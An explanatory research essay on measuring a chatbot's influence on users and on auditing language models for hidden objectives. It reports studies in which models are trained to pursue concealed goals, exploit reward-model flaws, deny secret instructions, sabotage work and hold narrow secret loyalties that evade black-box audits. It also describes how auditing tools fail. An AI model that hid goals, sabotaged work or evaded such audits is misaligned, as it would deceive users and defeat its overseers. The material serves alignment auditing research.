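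Finally, people began using ChatGPT for different things. The share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and the share of roleplay was 186% higher. Users followed a suggestion in 42.3% of conversations where they treated ChatGPT as a companion, and in 25.3% where they treated it as an adviser. A shift towards companionship would therefore raise the overall rate of followed suggestions even if the assistant behaved the same in each kind of conversation.

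Even when a suggestion is correctly labelled as followed, the user may have wanted to take that step anyway. Suppose the broadband assistant offers to compare R and S, and 80 of 100 users accept. If 70 of them would have asked for the comparison unprompted, the offer changed the next step for only 10. The better an assistant predicts what its users want, the more the acceptance rate overstates its influence. Declined suggestions can also have an effect, because a user who turns down an offer to hear about S's price guarantee has still learned that S has one.

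The logs don't contain the 70, but a researcher might count how often users asked for the comparison themselves in logged conversations where the assistant didn't offer it. But the assistant doesn't choose at random when to make the offer, so those users may differ from the ones who received it.

### When earlier turns affect both the suggestion and the outcome

An assistant is more likely to offer a comparison of R and S to someone who already seems interested in them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* gives experimental evidence that users shape replies in this way. In a study of people learning a board game, rewriting a message as a direct request for the next move made all four models tested answer more directly, and rewriting it as a question about the previous move made them describe the board more.

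The user's interest also depends partly on what the assistant said earlier. *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (2020) describes the same problem in medicine, where it is called time-dependent confounding. A patient's condition affects the next treatment, but earlier treatments have already changed that condition.

Suppose the broadband assistant has two chances to promote S's price guarantee. At the first, it does so for a random 1,000 of 2,000 users. Of those who hear about it, 60% then ask about prices, compared with 20% of the rest. At the second chance, the assistant promotes S to 80% of the users who asked about prices and 20% of those who didn't. These are the users for whom it made the same choice both times:

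| | Asked about prices | Didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| S promoted both times | 480 users, 60% pick S | 80 users, 20% pick S |
| S promoted neither time | 40 users, 50% pick S | 640 users, 10% pick S |

The researcher wants to know how many more users would pick S if the assistant always promoted it twice instead of never. The unadjusted rates in the two rows are 54% and 12%, a difference of 42 points. That is too high, because the assistant mostly gave the second promotion to users who were already interested in prices.

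The usual remedy is to compare similar people, here by looking within each column, which gives a difference of 10 points. That is too low because the first promotion worked largely by making people ask about prices, and comparing only people who asked, or only people who didn't, removes that effect.

Weighting solves the problem by counting each user in inverse proportion to how likely the assistant was to make its second choice for that kind of user. In the top row, 480 users had an 80% chance of a second promotion, so each counts 1.25 times, for a total of 600. The other 80 had a 20% chance, so each counts five times, for a total of 400. This restores the 60:40 mix that the first promotion produced, and 44% of the weighted group picks S. The same calculation for the bottom row gives 18%. The difference of 26 percentage points is the correct effect in this example.

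Weighting is one of the "g-methods", which are techniques for treatments that respond to their own earlier effects. Another, the g-formula, calculates the outcome under each strategy from the observed rates. If the assistant always promotes S, 60% of users ask about prices, and 60% of those users pick S. Of the 40% who don't ask, 20% pick S. The overall share picking S is therefore 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%.

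For a longer conversation, the weight is a product over all the turns. *Weighted Tensor Completion for Time-Series Causal Inference* (2019) gives the standard form:

w = Πₜ P(aₜ | earlier choices) / P(aₜ | earlier choices, everything observed about the user so far)

where aₜ is the assistant's choice at turn t. The numerator keeps the weights from varying too much. (The example above used 1 instead, which gives the same answer.) Without it, a conversation in which the assistant made a 20% choice at each of ten turns would count almost 10 million times, and one in which it made an 80% choice every time would count about nine times.

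Even with the numerator, weights accumulated over all time points make estimates imprecise, as Seya, Taguri and Ishii (2024) note in *Estimation of time-varying treatment effects using marginal structural models*. They propose weights for models that depend on only part of the treatment history. Researchers also cap extreme weights, typically at the 1st and 99th percentiles, according to *DeepBlip* (2025). Capping reduces noise but can bring back some of the confounding.

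These methods also require that nothing unrecorded affects both the assistant's next choice and the outcome. Fresh and Shin doubt that a recorded history meets this condition, because it may not capture the user's changing beliefs or engagement. This is a serious problem with a human adviser, who can pick up on tone of voice. An AI assistant can respond only to its input, so if two users' inputs are identical, any difference between the responses they receive comes from random sampling. If the log includes the whole input and the model version, the condition should hold.

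Outside researchers rarely have such a log. Donated transcripts may lack the system prompt, the assistant's stored notes about the user, and a record of any model changes. Almost no two conversations have identical histories, so researchers have to group them by features such as topic or tone. Users in the same group can still differ in ways that the assistant responded to.

The assistant's messages must also vary across similar conversations. If the assistant mentions S every time a user complains about frozen calls, the logs contain no examples of what those users do when it doesn't. Fresh and Shin suggest randomising the assistant's message at selected turns, which solves much of this problem but requires control of the system.

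### Crisis counsellors assigned by chance

Sometimes a platform has already randomised part of the process. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, used this to study Crisis Text Line, where volunteer counsellors text with people in distress. They analysed the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors and asked whether assigning a counsellor with a particular habit, such as writing long messages, leads to better outcomes.

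Simple correlations are misleading. Counsellors use more positive language in conversations that people later rate as helpful, but that could be because some people are easier to help. Conversations that reach a proper close average 28.4 messages, compared with 20.0 for those in which the person stops replying, partly because stopping early shortens a conversation.

The researchers measured each counsellor's habits in one half of their conversations and the outcomes in the other half, so that an unusually easy conversation couldn't affect both. They also compared counsellors only within the same shift, because counsellors choose their shifts, but the platform assigns conversations at random within each shift.

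After these corrections, counsellors who tended to have long conversations were no longer significantly more likely to bring a conversation to a proper close. Positive language also lost most of its apparent benefit. Writing longer messages and echoing the other person's words still predicted better ratings. When comparing two counsellors in a shift, a model using their habits correctly picked which would get the better ratings 56.6% of the time, but its accuracy for proper closes was only 50.8%, close to chance.

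This design measures the effect of choosing one counsellor over another. It doesn't show that training a counsellor to write longer messages would help, since counsellors who already write longer messages may also be more patient or experienced. An AI company that randomly routes users to different models creates similar data. A researcher could compare users who arrived in the same hour, but this would measure the effect of the whole model rather than one of its behaviours.

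### Model updates as natural experiments

Users' preferences don't change overnight when a company replaces a model, so a sudden change in the logs may be due to the new model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports such a change in the answers Mistral's chatbot gave when repeatedly asked the same questions. After the researchers' account moved to a new interface in late September, the chatbot's average score for presidential actions dropped from 3.20 to 2.50 in a single step, and its comments grew from about 31 characters to 90.

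The prompts were identical, so differences in what users asked can't explain the drop. But Mistral did not state which model was behind the new interface, so the drop reflects the combined effect of everything the company changed, which could include the model, its instructions or its reasoning mode.

With ordinary users, the evidence is harder to read. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for effects of three GPT version changes in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that offered access to OpenAI's models. They suspected that models trained on people's ideas feed those ideas back to users and narrow the range of what they talk about. They used a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend changes slope on a particular date. In its simplest form:

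D(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀)

D is the diversity of concepts in users' messages, t₀ is the date of the update, and c is the change in slope. On the main measure, which covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion, the slope turned downwards at all three updates. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect on diversity was negative for all six measures but significant for only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

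Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and acknowledge that something else may have changed around the same dates. A wandering trend can also appear to bend on dates when nothing happened, so it would help to run the same test on many dates without an update. A comparison before and after an update mostly compares different people, because nearly 95% of the users in a larger version of WildChat had only one conversation, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT*. And a fall in diversity doesn't show which way anyone's views moved.

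Users also react to a model being new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The way they phrased requests had stabilized with the old model, but after the switch it varied about as much as when a typical user first starts exploring. These users chose when to switch, so they may also have had new tasks in mind. Publicity can also change how users behave. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that posts about model changes in Reddit communities devoted to AI companions jumped after GPT-5's release. Someone who has read such posts may test the new model or argue with it, and their logs will then show a change that the model's replies didn't cause.

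A comparison group can remove from an estimate the changes that would have happened anyway. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) studied a Chinese platform that introduced an AI agent for everyone at once, and used a similar platform without one as the control. In the broadband example, suppose the share of users picking S rises from 22% to 34% after an update, and from 22% to 26% on a rival website whose assistant didn't change. The estimated effect is 12 − 4 = 8 points. This assumes the share would have risen equally on both websites without the update, which may be false if the first website also launched an advertising campaign for S that week.

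A gradual rollout can provide a better control group. Mistral moved its users to the new interface in phases from 14 September, so for a while some had the new version and others the old one. If the order was unrelated to what users wanted, a researcher could compare the two groups' logs from the same days, when both groups were reading the same news. The researcher would need to know when each user moved, which chat logs may not record.

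## Testing for a hidden objective

An assistant that recommends plan S more often than its baseline may be pursuing a goal, such as sending business to the company behind S. It may also have picked up a habit from its training data, or S may be a good plan. The difference matters because a goal also affects conversations the auditor hasn't tested. An assistant that serves the company behind S may also promote that company's mobile phones, which an assistant that names S out of habit wouldn't do.

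Deleting an instruction from the system prompt, such as one to promote sponsored flights, shows what the instruction did, but leaves in place any goal the model learned in training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues count a model as having an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing it across many settings, including ones outside its training. The objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked. Both conditions concern behaviour, so an auditor can test them without examining the model's inner workings.

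### Comparing explanations by likelihood

Suppose an assistant recommends S in 14 of 40 conversations. The auditor suspects a goal of selling S and expects it to produce a rate of 40%. A benign assistant with no preference among the five plans would recommend S 20% of the time. The likelihood of each explanation is the probability it assigns to the result, which for a rate p is proportional to

L(p) = p¹⁴ (1 − p)²⁶

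L(0.4) is about 9 times L(0.2), so the suspected goal fits the 40 conversations much better than indifference does. But if S has good terms, a benign assistant might recommend it 30% of the time. L(0.4) is only 1.02 times L(0.3), so in that case the same conversations are almost no evidence of a goal.

More conversations would help, but slowly. If the true rate is 40%, reaching a ratio of 20 takes about 29 conversations against the 20% baseline and about 133 against the 30% one. Picking conversations where the explanations predict very different rates is more efficient. For a user who makes no video calls and wants the cheapest plan, an honest assistant might recommend S 5% of the time, while an assistant with a goal of selling S might recommend it 30% of the time. About nine such conversations would be enough to reach a ratio of 20.

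The auditor has to choose the 40% before seeing the data. An auditor who chose 35% afterward would have an explanation that fits at least as well as any baseline. The ratio also isn't the probability that the assistant has the goal. If 1 in 100 assistants had the goal, a ratio of 9 would raise the probability for this assistant from 1% to a little over 8%.

When the auditor has no particular goal in mind, it is possible to infer one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, pair each reply from the suspect model with a baseline model's reply to the same prompt. They assume that the goal is a weighted sum of features of the text, and that the suspect's reply tends to score higher:

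P(suspect's reply scores higher) = σ(α θ·Δφ)

Δφ is the difference in features between the two replies, θ is the list of weights, α is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. Many sets of weights fit the same replies, so the method produces a range of plausible weights instead of a single answer. In the main test, the model being examined had been trained to be less toxic. Training the original model on the inferred goal reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the real goal.

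With this formula, adding pairs of replies narrows the range even when the pairs conflict. A narrower range therefore can't show that the inferred goal is correct, although Bou and colleagues treat it as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. If the features don't capture who earns the commission, the method may assign high confidence to a goal that correlates with it, such as a preference for price guarantees.

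### A blind audit by four teams

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced the blind audit, in which teams investigate a model without knowing how its trainers altered it. The objective they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training in imitation of human judges. They invented 52 flaws in these reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, and then trained the model in three stages:

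1. It read synthetic articles, memos and abstracts that described the 52 flaws as fact.
2. It received examples of replies exploiting 47 of the flaws, and then rewards for exploiting them itself.
3. It learned, during the same reward training, not to reveal the objective under hostile questioning.

The model also began to exploit the other five flaws, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. A model that had merely learned 47 tricks would not have done this. The researchers then showed it several news articles, one of which reported a new flaw, and asked about a different article. When the new flaw was a preference for needless blocks of code, the model sometimes put one in its answer.

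The model might have become suggestible in general, so the researchers repeated the test with articles that attributed such preferences to four other entities, including mathematicians and academic reviewers. They then subtracted the effect of these articles from the original effect. The difference was near zero before the second stage of training and rose during it. This comparison swaps the beneficiary, changing whom the suggestion would please while keeping the suggestion itself similar.

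Four teams then looked for the objective. Two could use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | The same | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | The same, without sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations through an API | No | More than 70 |

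All three successful teams found the synthetic documents, which made up 1 in 10,000 items in one of the training datasets they received. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, checked which features became active, and found a feature that led to the documents. An ordinary search of the data for text similar to that sentence would have ranked one of the documents 20th. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's replies, which got the model to mention reward models and gave the team a term to search for.

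Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model on each quirk separately. This doesn't prove that an audit needs training data, because Team 3 got its clues from conversation alone, and the teams differed in size and experience. Real training data also rarely contains documents that spell out the hidden goal. An outside auditor of the broadband assistant would be in Team 4's position.

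*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with a simpler method and released the model. Like the original, this model exploited flaws that it hadn't been rewarded for exploiting. The original model revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of attempts when writing the user's messages and in 11.4% when continuing a text about the assistant, but both rates were close to zero in the replication. No blind teams took part, so the replication supports the method of implanting a goal but doesn't test whether auditors can find that goal.

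### Fifty-six models for an AI auditor

People can play this game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They implanted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, which made 56 models. The behaviours included flattery, a covert preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and steering conversations towards emotional attachment. The four ways combined two methods of teaching the behaviour, from documents describing it or from example conversations, with two methods of training the model not to confess.

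The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
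| Continuing a reply that the auditor has started, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activation steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The advantage of the top three techniques depended on the second model. When the agent had to write its own prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. No tool added more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received a more robust form of training against confession. Nobody knows which kind of training is most like the way a model would acquire a goal naturally, so 58% is a poor guide to how often a real audit would succeed.

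Some tools found good evidence but didn't help the agent, partly because it didn't always use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The agent could also fail to follow up on good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

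The ten guesses inflate the success rates. The rates also don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model, since all 56 models had something to find.

### False alarms on harmless models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues included two benign versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as baselines in a blind audit at Anthropic. They trained three other versions to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide the sabotage. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

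The auditor classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was one. The benign models still showed warning signs. One, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report, and the auditor gave each benign model a nonzero chance of being a saboteur, though below 50%. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time, so this result doesn't show that the false alarm rate is low.

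Petri's overall summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Petri had flagged individual incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these did not stand out in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. The human auditor identified both saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

According to Treutlein and colleagues, Petri would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the publicly released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less. But the benign models also scored significantly worse than the released model, so using it as the baseline would probably have made all five models look suspicious, because it lacked the extra training they shared.

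Asking users or the model about a hidden objective takes less work, but users often fail to notice promotion, as in the eBook experiment, and the model may deny it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 ordinary tasks with and without a secret instruction, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. When questioned, the model never admitted to the instruction. After being trained on 770 short examples of honest answers about whether its previous answer was correct, it admitted to the secret instruction almost every time, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of conversations without one.

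This check is promising for an operator or developer who can retrain the assistant. It detects whether a secret instruction exists but not whether the instruction had any effect, since the model completed the hidden task in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. The experiment covered only goals given in the prompt, so it doesn't show that a model would disclose a goal it learned in training.

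Some goals affect only a narrow set of conversations. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that automated audit scores for models with a narrow secret loyalty stayed near those of untrained baselines unless the auditor knew who the loyalty was meant to benefit. Even then, detection remained low overall.

### Scoring a goal against chance

Measures of goal-directedness ask how much better a proposed goal predicts behaviour than chance does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

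1. Assume that the mouse values cheese, and predict each choice with a probability proportional to exp(β × value). A β of zero means random choice, and a large β means that the mouse nearly always picks the better option.
2. Find the β that predicts the mouse's behaviour best. Here it gives the cheese side a probability of 80%.
3. Average the logarithm of the predicted probabilities, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

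score = E[ log P(choice | goal) − log P(choice | chance) ]

The mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

An assistant that recommends S 40% of the time and each of the other four plans 15% of the time scores 0.105 out of a possible 1.61 for the goal of recommending S. This score equals the KL divergence of its recommendations from an even spread. An honest assistant that recommended S at that rate on the plan's merits would score the same, which is a limitation of any comparison with chance. Replacing chance with the benign reference's probabilities would fix this, although that is an adaptation of the method.

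The score also doesn't distinguish pursuing S from avoiding it. An assistant that never recommends S and divides its recommendations equally among the others scores 0.22, because the goal of avoiding S predicts its behaviour well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance at the proposed goal. They also warn against scoring a language model on its own text. Any fixed behaviour is perfectly directed at producing that same behaviour, so it is better to score an outcome outside the model, such as the user's choice.

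A weak score may reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by comparing performance with what the model could achieve if it used its full abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full ability − random)

One study tested models on openly assigned tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower from blocks of uncertain height. It measured each required skill separately to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. Most models fell short of that estimate, often because they measured the blocks too few times.

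The eBook experiment provides rough numbers for a covert goal. Chance gives 20.0%, the covert persuader reached 40.7%, and the open persuader, which stands in for full ability, reached 61.2%. After subtracting chance from both, the covert persuader's score is 20.7/41.2, or about 0.5. It had the same goal as the open persuader but also had to hide it, so a middling score can come from restraint or from a weak goal.

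### A goal, a habit or a good plan

A goal may score high even if it isn't the agent's real one. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' tests, an agent earned a reward for reaching any square in a wide area, and it headed for the nearest ones. The narrower goal of reaching only those squares scored higher than the real goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that this problem has no general solution. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and an observer can always divide the goals more finely. The paper concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that we can measure only how well a chosen description fits. That seems right if the question is what a model's one true goal is. But an auditor has the easier task of choosing among a few explanations with different consequences,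 and can do this by changing the situation until their predictions differ.

| Change made by the auditor | Goal of earning commission | Goal of helping the company behind S | Habit of naming S | S has the best terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission moves from S to R | Lean moves to R | Stays on S | Stays on S | Stays on S |
| The company behind S takes over plan T | Stays on S | Spreads to T | Stays on S | Stays on S |
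| S and R exchange prices, speeds and guarantees | Stays on S | Stays on S | Stays on S | Moves to R |

A lean toward S that persists through all three changes is probably a habit, which flattering reviews in the training data could have produced without any goal. It would also fit a goal of selling only S. The two are equally bad for someone choosing a broadband plan, but they call for different remedies, and a model with a goal may find another way to promote S when the operator blocks one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines changes to an agent's environment with an examination of its internal activity, which might help when behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a habit from a goal.

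It is also unclear how well success with implanted goals carries over to natural ones. The AuditBench models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training tends to leave a small, readable trace inside a model, whereas a natural goal might come from many sources at once. On the other hand, their trainers taught them to resist questioning, which a model with a natural goal might not do.

### Steps of an audit

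1. **Name the candidate beneficiaries.** For the broadband assistant, these include the operator, the model's developer and the company behind each plan. Write down what each goal predicts before collecting any data, and include a beneficiary that nobody suspects as a check on the method.
2. **Swap them.** Keep the conversation the same and change only who benefits. Suppose five companies take turns at owning each plan, so that the plans' merits cancel out. In 250 conversations, the assistant recommends company A's plan 28% of the time and each of the other four companies' plans 18% of the time on average. The 10-point difference has a 95% interval of about 3 to 17, and it remains significant after a correction for testing five companies.
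3. **Compare with a benign reference.** Run the same swaps on models with similar training but without the suspected objective, ideally more than two of them. Don't tell the auditor which model is which. Read the most suspicious conversations individually, since averages can hide them, and calculate the likelihood ratio against the best benign explanation instead of chance.
4. **Test on new topics.** Set some topics aside from the start. If the assistant serves company A, it may also play down a news story about the company's price rises or discourage a customer from complaining, even with no plan to sell. If it treats all five companies alike on these topics, the goal is narrower than the auditor supposed, or the lean is only a habit.
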